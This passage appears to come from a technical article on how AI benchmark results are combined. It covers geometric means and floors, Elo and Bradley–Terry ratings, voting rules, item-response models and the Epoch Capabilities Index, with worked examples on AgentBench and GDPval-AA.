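Adding a small constant to every score has the same problem. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, sets its floor at 10<sup>−9</sup> on a scale from 0 to 1. The floor has a negligible effect on other scores, as the paper notes, but it determines the result for any organisation that scores zero on any metric. Two perfect scores and a zero give a geometric mean of 0.001 with this floor and 0.22 with a floor of 0.01.

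The same arbitrariness affects a prominent estimate of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57%, the equally weighted average of its scores in ten cognitive domains. GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Fourati, whose average for the same model is 58%, argues that a system without such a basic faculty isn't general, and reports a geometric mean of 16%. That figure uses a floor of 0.0001 percentage points in place of the zero. A floor of one point would raise it to about 39%, and the Token Efficiency Index's floor would lower it to about 8%.

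Fourati prefers to average the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. This avoids choosing a single degree of compensation, but the floor still matters for about half of that range. At *p* = −1, a floor of one point would raise GPT-5's score from 0% to about 9%. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match.

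A designer who uses a geometric mean should therefore choose a meaningful floor, such as the lowest success rate that the test can reliably distinguish from zero. If each of AgentBench's 100 browsing tasks counted as one attempt, an agent with a true success rate of up to about 3% could plausibly score zero. With a floor of 3 points, claude-2 would have a geometric mean of 1.99 and rank sixth.

For most models, the choice between the two means matters less. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked the systems on two collections of language-understanding tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Arithmetic and geometric means produced the same top seven on each. The rest of the order differed more, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the full rankings was only 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE.

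### Ratios, running times and the Human Development Index

In a classic argument from computer engineering, Fleming and Wallace held in 1986 that the geometric mean is the correct way to average results that have been divided by those of a reference machine. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and computer B runs them in 10 and 100. Relative to A, B's times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks five times slower. Relative to B, A's times are 0.1 and 10, so A looks five times slower. The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, so the two computers tie whichever is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, uses the same contradiction between arithmetic means to argue for geometric means of such ratios.

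Dividing scores by a baseline therefore can't change how geometric means rank agents. On AgentBench, the ranking is the same whether a designer divides by the average of 27 models, divides by the average of ten, or leaves the percentages alone, so designers don't have to agree on how much a puzzle point is worth. This holds only for multiplication and division. Minimum-to-maximum scaling subtracts the lowest score first, so the worst model in each environment gets a zero there and a geometric mean of zero overall.

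Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer A needs 1,001 seconds for the two programs and B needs 110, so anyone who has to run both should buy B, yet their geometric means are equal. Smith also used Fleming and Wallace's own example, in which the processor with the best geometric mean of the three took the most time to run the weighted mix of programs.

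Smith's objection to the geometric mean is decisive when the results add up to something the user cares about, such as hours, money or completed tasks. It doesn't apply if there is no such total, as when a designer wants to describe breadth of ability.

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income for each country. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean, so high income could fully make up for poor health. The programme changed to a geometric mean so that a weak result in any dimension would lower the index more, and a 1% fall in any of the three would lower it equally.

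The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs this created. Very poor countries have income scores near zero, where a small gain has a large effect on the index. If a country scores 0.6 for health and 0.1 for income, a rise in income to 0.111 offsets a fall in health to 0.54. The change therefore reduced the weight of longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, which few users of the index were likely to notice. Ravallion argued that another formula could have limited compensation without this effect. Agent scores have the same problem. An agent that improves from 1% to 2% in browsing could lose half its household score with no change in its geometric mean.

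### Matching the rule to the use

An assistant that must work in every environment needs a score that penalises weak results. A geometric mean with a justified floor does this while still rewarding progress in each one. The minimum score suits cases where the worst environment alone limits what the agent can do.

A designer can also allow compensation at one level and limit it at another. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates harnesses by how well they work with different models. For each model, it takes an arithmetic mean across benchmarks, so a harness can make up for a poor result on one benchmark with a good result on another. It then takes a geometric mean across models, which penalises a harness that works badly with any one of them.

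Some failures should not be offset by strong results elsewhere. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the invented example of a law firm testing an assistant that drafts research memos. The firm's red line is any citation that leads nowhere and survives a lawyer's review, however many correct statements the assistant makes. The assistant passes on one type of request with ordinary document retrieval, but fails on another, where two such citations remain in 200 memos. Reynolds stresses that the red line reflects the firm's values and isn't a measurement. Finding no bad citations in 200 memos wouldn't prove that the rate is zero.

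A search for dangerous capabilities should use a model's maximum score across domains, because one strong harmful skill is enough to make a model dangerous. Suppose one model scores 90 in a harmful domain and 5 in seven others, while a second model scores 20 in all eight. The first model is more dangerous, but only the maximum ranks it higher. Its arithmetic mean (15.6), geometric mean (7.2) and minimum (5) are all below the second model's 20.

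The scores need a scale on which equal numbers mean roughly equal danger, such as closeness to the performance of a human expert who could cause serious harm. With raw percentages, the highest score may come from the easiest test. The highest score also tends to overstate ability, because it is often partly due to luck. If a model were equally good in eight domains and each score had a standard error of 5 points, its highest score would be about 7 points too high on average. Repeating the test in the highest-scoring domain would correct most of this error.

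Many attacks need several skills in sequence, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and avoiding detection. For an agent working alone, a weakness at any stage can stop the attack, so the evaluator should combine the scores for the stages with a minimum or a product, then take the maximum over the kinds of attack. But if a person could supply the missing skill, the weakness offers little protection, so the evaluator should also look at the strongest stage.

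## Ranking by head-to-head comparison

A designer can record which of two models did better on each task and estimate ratings from many of these comparisons, instead of combining scores. This avoids having to decide how many points in a card game equal one point on a shell task. The method also works for tasks with no natural score, such as making a slide deck, because a judge can pick the better of two results without a marking scheme.

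### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess. It assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings mean even chances, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1760 on GDPval-AA v2, its test of professional work. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 1668, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 1600. Kimi K3 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 68 points, and 10<sup>−68/400</sup> is about 0.68, so Kimi K3 should win 1/(1 + 0.68) of their matches, or about 60%. The same formula gives Claude Fable 5 a 63% chance against Kimi K3 and a 72% chance against Claude Opus 4.8.

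Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Each competitor has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s<sub>A</sub>* / (*s<sub>A</sub>* + *s<sub>B</sub>*). Setting *s* to 10<sup>*R*/400</sup> gives Elo's formula. The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. It gives Kimi K3 odds of 1.48 to 1 against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 odds of 1.70 to 1 against Kimi K3, so it must give Claude Fable 5 odds of 1.48 × 1.70, or 2.51 to 1, against Claude Opus 4.8.

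In chess, ratings change after every game. The winner gains *K*(1 − *P*) points and the loser gives up the same number, where *P* is the winner's predicted chance of winning and *K* is typically 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, Kimi K3 would gain 13 points for a win against Claude Opus 4.8 and lose 19 for a loss. Updating after every game suits players whose skill changes, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *Ranking Unraveled* (2025), a study of rating methods for language models, lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with Elo.

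A released model usually stays the same, so testers can fit all the matches at once and choose the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings stop changing when each competitor's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so testers also have to fix one rating as an anchor.

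### Matches judged by models and by people

For the current version of GDPval-AA, v2.1, Artificial Analysis has agents produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for 220 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 then judges two anonymous submissions for the same task against each other. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Early comparisons spread each model across tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones tend to pair models with similar ratings, because a comparison with an obvious favourite provides little information.

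At the end of November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. A 10-point lead means winning 51% of matches, and each rating has a 95% margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. These ratings aren't comparable with the July ones because version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, whereas version 2 used human professional work as its anchor, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

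All three judges come from companies whose models are also being compared. Using a panel limits the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own model family, but doesn't help if all three share a bias, such as favoring longer reports.

In human-vote arenas such as Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare the models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Chatbot Arena collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year. Its ratings measure which answers visitors prefer on whatever prompts they type, and visitors can't easily check whether a long technical answer is correct.

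Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the arena favoured large developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private models there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold all but their best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models towards voters' tastes. The arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that testing more models isn't unfair to other developers, because any developer may submit more.

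Even if the rules are the same for everyone, publishing only the best result inflates a rating, just as luck inflates a model's highest score across domains. Picking the best of 27 equally good models, each rated with a standard error of 10 points, would inflate the rating by about 20 points on average. New votes after release would remove this inflation, but not an advantage from training on what voters like, because the model really would win more votes.

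CAISI's scores look like Elo ratings too, but CAISI calculates them from task results with an item-response model.

### Turning a score table into matches

Any table of scores can supply matches, because in each environment a model beats every model that scored lower. The six models in the AgentBench table form 15 pairs, so the eight environments provide 120 matches, 40 for each model.

| Model | Wins out of 40 | Win rate | Published overall score |
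|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 38 | 95% | 4.01 |
| claude-3 opus | 26 | 65% | 3.11 |
| claude-2 | 23 | 58% | 2.49 |
| chat-bison-001 | 14 | 35% | 1.39 |
| claude-instant | 10 | 25% | 1.60 |
| text-davinci-002 | 9 | 23% | 1.25 |

Bradley–Terry ratings would rank these models in the same order as their number of wins. This always happens when every model plays every other equally often, so the ratings are mainly useful when some models have faced stronger opponents than others.

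Chat-bison-001 overtakes claude-instant because it scored higher in five of the eight environments. Two of those wins, in the database and the knowledge graph, were by about 2 points, while claude-instant's three wins were by 7 points or more. Head-to-head comparison does not count the size of a win, so claude-2's 0.3-point lead over gpt-4 in shopping counts as much as gpt-4's 29-point lead in browsing. A designer can reduce this problem by treating differences within the margin of error as ties.

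A match result also doesn't show how well either model did. AA-Briefcase, the office-project test in the Artificial Analysis index, reports both a rating and the share of pass-or-fail checks that a model's work met. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, 1574, and met 56% of the checks, while Kimi K3 came second with 1543 and met only 51%. The ratings could have been the same if every model had met a tenth as many checks.

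The rating and the checks can also rank models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1501, 113 points above Claude Sonnet 5's 1388, but it met 41.8% of the checks and Claude Sonnet 5 met 42.3%. The rating also includes judges' opinions of analysis and presentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly strong on presentation. For someone who cares mostly about correct work, the two models are nearly tied.

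A rating is especially unsuitable as a warning about a dangerous capability, because the top-rated model may be unable to carry out an attack that matters, or every model on the list may be able to.

### Cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, every option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Agents with different specialities can form the same kind of cycle. Suppose three models have these scores:

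| Model | Shell | Web | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Model A beats B on shell tasks and games, B beats C on shell tasks and web tasks, and C beats A on web tasks and games. Each model wins three of its six matches, so all three have the same Elo rating. The ratings predict that A and B are evenly matched, but A wins two of their three matches.

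No other ratings would fix this, because odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of 120 points, so A would have to be 120 points above B, B 120 above C, and C 120 above A. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for every three agents, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first add up to zero.

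The plain average doesn't show the cycle either, since every model averages 46.7. A buyer who needs an agent for shell work should choose A, but can only see that from the separate scores.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle among programs that play Go. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

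Their remedy, multidimensional Elo, gives each player two extra numbers. If A has *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and B has *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, the method adds *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> to A's log-odds of winning. This term changes sign when A and B swap places, and it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. For the Go programs it predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%, with the right favourite each time. But each player now has three numbers instead of a single score.

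Elo can mislead even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents, A, B and C, that compete in five events. C beats each of the others in most events, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating. This happens if, for example, C beats both rivals in three of the five events and A beats B in four. A and C then have six wins each, because A's large margin over B makes up for its losses to C.

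### Copies of agents and tasks

Adding copies of a competitor can change the other competitors' ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99% probability, so all three have equal Elo ratings. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B nearly always beats two opponents and A nearly always loses to two. B's Elo rating is then about 180 points above A's, although A still beats B 99% of the time.

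Copies can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo's predicted win rate for A against C falls to 63%.

Leaderboards contain many near-identical entries. In November, four Anthropic models each appeared twice in the top 15 entries on GDPval-AA, at different levels of reasoning effort. If two settings of a model have the same strengths and weaknesses, listing both gives extra weight to matches against that kind of opponent.

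Duplicate tasks skew a head-to-head ranking, as they do a plain average. In the table of models A, B and C, adding a second shell test with the same results as the first would give A five wins, B four and C three.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. The method sets up a game between two imaginary players, one choosing a mix of agents to maximize the score and the other choosing a mix of tasks to minimize it. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their mix. The task player's mix then sets the weights for averaging each agent's scores. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so copies of a task share the weight that one copy would have had. In the example, the two shell tests would each get a sixth of the weight and the three models would tie again.

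Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, and human players ranked level with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the collection had too many games that suited the programs and too few that needed human skills.

The method has serious drawbacks for a capability score. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to an early version of AgentBench with 25 models, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six environments. Shopping was the only environment where gpt-4 didn't come first, and with these weights gpt-4 tied with gpt-3.5-turbo. The weights also depend heavily on which agents take part. In a test with eight Atari agents, the method gave weight to only four of 54 games. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player, it replaced three of those four games with others.

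Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale, a requirement that head-to-head comparison was meant to avoid. It doesn't let the designer give database work more weight than games. It is better suited to finding redundant tests than to setting the weights of a published score.

### Environments as voters

A table of rankings resembles an election in which each environment is a voter and each model is a candidate. A Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, gives a model one point for every rival it beats in each environment. The win column in the AgentBench table is a Borda count. Mean win rate, the average share of rivals a model beats, is the same count divided by the largest possible total, so it produces the same ranking.

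Stanford University's HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, made mean win rate popular. Its tests used different metrics, which a plain average couldn't sensibly combine, but a win rate can be calculated from just the order of the models on each test. The drawback is that a model's win rate depends on the other models in the comparison. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that Stanford introduced in 2025, instead averages scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

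A new rival can even reverse the order of two other models. Suppose A beats B in three environments out of five. Then a third model, C, joins:

| Environments | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, database, knowledge graph | A | B | C |
| Web, games | B | C | A |

Before C joined, A won 60% of its comparisons and B won 40%. Now A has won six out of ten and B has won seven, so B ranks first, even though neither model's scores have changed and C is the weakest of the three. C changes the ranking because it finishes between B and A in the two environments where A does badly.

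Rofin and colleagues built up the rankings of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one system at a time and counted how often adding a system changed the order of those already ranked. On average, this happened about eight times with the Borda rule and fewer than three times with Copeland's rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats in a majority of tests minus the number it loses to. It never happened when systems were ranked by their plain average.

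The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. With at least three models and two environments, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the environments' rankings are.
- If every environment ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each environment orders those two.
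- No single environment decides the overall ranking by itself.

Borda counts and mean win rates break the third condition, as the example shows. Ranking each pair of models by which one wins in a majority of environments meets the third condition but breaks the first, because it can produce a cycle. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average of scores, which uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But if a designer rescales scores by the highest and lowest in the group before averaging, adding a model can still reverse the order of two others.

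In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs between its tasks, and its sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models, alter the overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, they found that the more diverse ones were more sensitive.

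Adding a model can reverse the order of two others only if the environments rank the models differently. Some difference is expected in a composite of shell, web, database and game tasks, which is diverse by design; if every environment gave the same ranking, one would be enough. Model rankings agreed only weakly across the nine agent benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' reliability study, so a win rate computed from them would probably be unstable. The designer of a composite can test for this by removing each model in turn and checking whether the others change order.

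### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may follow a pattern that avoids the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patterns in HELM's results on a general-knowledge exam with 57 subjects. The voters in the study are metrics, such as accuracy, response time and answer length, and each subject is a separate election.

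A search through sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and reversals of the Borda ranking in 44. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth in the Borda ranking, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. These counts measure how many subjects have at least one cycle or reversal, not how often a typical choice of models and metrics causes one. Accuracy and speed also conflict more directly than shell and database skills do, so cycles may be rarer among agent environments, and there are none among the six models in the AgentBench table.

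One pattern that guarantees a consistent majority ranking is single-peakedness. Imagine the models in a line from the fastest to the most accurate. A voter that rewards speed ranks the fastest model first, one that rewards accuracy ranks the most accurate first, and one that rewards a balance ranks a model somewhere in the middle first. Each voter ranks the other models lower the further they are from its first choice in either direction. If every voter's ranking fits this pattern on the same line, the rankings are single-peaked and majority comparisons can't form a cycle.

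For three models, this means that at least one never comes last. In the cycle of A, B and C, each model comes last once. In the example where C reverses A and B, B never comes last, so a majority ranking exists. That ranking is A, B, C, and A stays above B whether or not C is included.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This pattern guarantees a consistent overall ranking, as do two others they describe. A designer can check for these patterns before choosing a majority rule, but has to repeat the check whenever a new model is added.

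Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule that makes cycles visible. It assigns each agent a probability of being chosen as the winner, set so that no other lottery would beat this one on average in majority comparisons. An agent that beats every other gets 100%, while three agents in an even cycle get a third each. Removing the winners and repeating the process produces a full ranking. Applied to the early AgentBench results, the rule gave the first six places to single models, starting with gpt-4. No remaining model beat all the others, so chatglm and text-bison-001 shared most of the probability for the next place.

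Voting rules can also predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players using 28,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, then compared the rankings with the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors. Elo made significantly more, and the Borda count did worse than Elo.

Applying several ranking rules to the same results shows which parts of a ranking depend on the rule. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, for a contest in which agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances. All the agents used the same language model, so the contest compared harnesses. The organisers chose Elo because random variations in the settings made raw scores hard to compare. They also calculated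 rankings with maximal lotteries, Copeland's rule and a third voting method. The same three agents were the top three under every method. Lower places are less certain, since only five agents did significantly better than the baseline.

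## Estimating ability and difficulty together with item-response models

Elo ratings come from matches between AI models. An item-response model instead treats each attempt at a task as a match between an AI model and the task, which the AI model wins by solving it. Fitting the item-response model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the method to work by Lord, Novick and Birnbaum in 1968 and contrasts it with classical test theory, which uses only total scores.

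### The model for a single task

The simplest version needs one number for the model, its ability *θ*, and one for the task, its difficulty *δ*:

P(success) = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7, on every task. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the opponent. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the time a human takes as the measure of difficulty.

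The abilities and difficulties are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The search raises its estimate of a model's ability if the model solves more tasks than the current estimate predicts, and raises its estimate of a task's difficulty if models fail the task more often than predicted. It stops when the predicted number of successes equals the actual number for every model and every task.

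A second version adds a slope *α* for each task:

P(success) = σ(*α*(*θ* − *δ*))

On a task with a slope of 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A low slope means success depends heavily on something other than general ability, such as luck, unclear instructions or specialised knowledge.

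Either version can shorten testing. A task that a model is almost certain to pass or fail provides little information, so a tester who already knows the tasks' difficulties can pick ones near the model's level. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) proposes an adaptive test of this kind, which needs far fewer attempts than running a whole benchmark.

### Comparing models that took different tests

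Because tasks have their own place on the scale, two models can be compared even if they have no tasks in common, as long as other results link them. Suppose model A scores 50% on a shell test and 27% on a web test, and model B takes only the web test and scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 1, A's results imply that the web test is one unit harder than the shell test. B's ability is therefore one unit above A's, and B should score about 73% on the shell test.

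That prediction depends entirely on A being typical. If A is unusually weak on the web, and most models of its ability would score 40% there, the web test is only 0.4 units harder than the shell test. B's expected shell score then falls from 73% to 60%, although B's results haven't changed. If ten models linked the two tests, their individual strengths and weaknesses would partly cancel out.

Without any link between two groups of models and tests, the groups can't be compared, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty in one group would leave all the predictions the same. A link through scores near 0% or 100% is almost as bad, because a wide range of abilities fits such scores. For this reason, Ho and colleagues suspect that their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

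Sets of AI test results often have little overlap. Developers rarely run new models on old, saturated tests, and Stanford AIMS Lab calls the resulting gaps "missing by design" because which models have results is related to how capable they are. *Epoch AI*, a web profile of the organisation, reports that Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index with many private benchmarks, but too few results connect it to the public data for the two sets of scores to be comparable.

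An AI model can also have too few results of its own. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability using only ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks. Kimi K3's confidence interval was wider than those of the other models because they had results from more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because an item-response model with a single ability can't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at developing exploits than at other cyber work.

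AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more tasks than the exams that statisticians designed the standard tools for, and the models' abilities often form clusters instead of a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 test conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools. The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster ones handled them, but could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

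### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the version with slopes to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Results for single tasks are often unpublished, while overall scores exist for many benchmarks old and new. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, published as the index value. *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's slope. For a whole benchmark, the slope also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If some are very easy and others very hard, the score rises gradually over a wide range of capability.

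As an example, Epoch compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is the original set of abstract puzzles in the ARC series.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
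| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty but is of little use for others. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a range almost three times as wide.

Actual scores scatter around these curves. Epoch assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. If *μ* is the expected score, the standard deviation of actual scores is

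2*σ<sub>b</sub>*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

Here *σ<sub>b</sub>* is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. The scatter equals *σ<sub>b</sub>* when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. A success rate on *n* independent tasks scatters in the same way, so the index in effect treats each benchmark as a test of 1/(4*σ<sub>b</sub>*²) tasks. With a noise level of 0.1, that is 25 tasks, even if the benchmark has thousands. The noise is larger than chance alone would produce because it also includes everything else that moves a score off the curve, such as differences in harness and skills that a model has only in that area.

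Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where scores are most informative. All of a qualifying model's scores count, though Epoch moves any below 0.001 or above 0.999 to those limits. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the mean with a 90% interval.

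This scale needs two fixed values, rather than the one that Elo ratings need, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A model with a score of 174 should get about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. When Hong tested the two models on real work tasks, neither met the standard of an Epoch employee.

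GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 had earlier been 166, when Lee compared it with Claude Fable 5.1's 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even without new results of its own. Lee also reported domain scores, with GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Domain scores use the general scale, so GPT-6 Astra did as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 170 would.

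### The weights inside the estimate

An item-response model has no table of weights, but its results still depend on some tasks more than others.

If all tasks share the same slope, every task counts equally. Each model's predicted number of successes has to match its actual number, so two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they solved.

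When slopes can differ between tasks, the fit matches a total of successes weighted by each task's slope. For example, two models attempt four equally difficult tasks, two with a slope of 1 and two with a slope of 2. The first model solves only the tasks with a slope of 2, and the second solves only the tasks with a slope of 1. Both succeed on 50% of tasks, but the first model's estimated ability is 0.42 above the tasks' difficulty and the second's is 0.42 below it. On a new task of the same difficulty with a slope of 1, the first model's predicted chance of success is 60% and the second's is 40%.

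Epoch's equations imply something similar for benchmarks. If a model's expected score is *p*, one more point of capability raises that score by *α<sub>b</sub>p*(1 − *p*). Dividing this by the standard deviation of the noise and squaring the result gives the benchmark's approximate pull on the estimate:

pull ≈ *α<sub>b</sub>*²*p*(1 − *p*) / (4*σ<sub>b</sub>*²)

The index is roughly a weighted average of the capability estimates each benchmark would give on its own. At equal noise and a score of 50% on both, ARC-AGI gets about 6.9 times the weight of WeirdML, because their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 and (0.21/0.08)² is about 6.9. The ratio is squared because, on a steeper benchmark, each percentage point moves the estimate further and the same gain in capability produces more percentage points.

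A benchmark has the most weight in a model's capability estimate when the model scores 50% on it, and about a fifth of that weight when the model scores 95%. ARC-AGI stops outweighing WeirdML at a capability of about 163, where ARC-AGI is nearly saturated. For a model at 174, WeirdML has about five times the weight of ARC-AGI. This automatic adjustment is an advantage over a fixed-weight average, in which someone has to notice that a test is saturated and remove it.

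According to Epoch AI, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks with the most signal. "Signal" here means information about the ability that the benchmarks share. If results in one environment correlate poorly with results in the others, the fit gives that environment a low slope, a high noise level or both, so it has less influence on the index.

Suppose an index has nine benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.15 and a noise level of 0.1. A tenth benchmark, for cyber-attacks, has half the slope and twice the noise. When a model scores about 50% on all ten, the cyber benchmark has a sixteenth of the weight of any other, and less than 1% of the total weight. If the model's cyber score then rose from 50% to 95% and its other scores stayed the same, its index value would rise by only about 0.2 points.

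This is reasonable for an estimate of general capability, because a cyber score that barely correlates with the other nine is poor evidence about what they have in common, but it would be a serious failure in a warning about cyber-attacks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its field.

The fit treats each benchmark's noise as independent, so a larger group of similar benchmarks has more influence on the result, as it would in an average that counts benchmarks equally. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight without adding any data.

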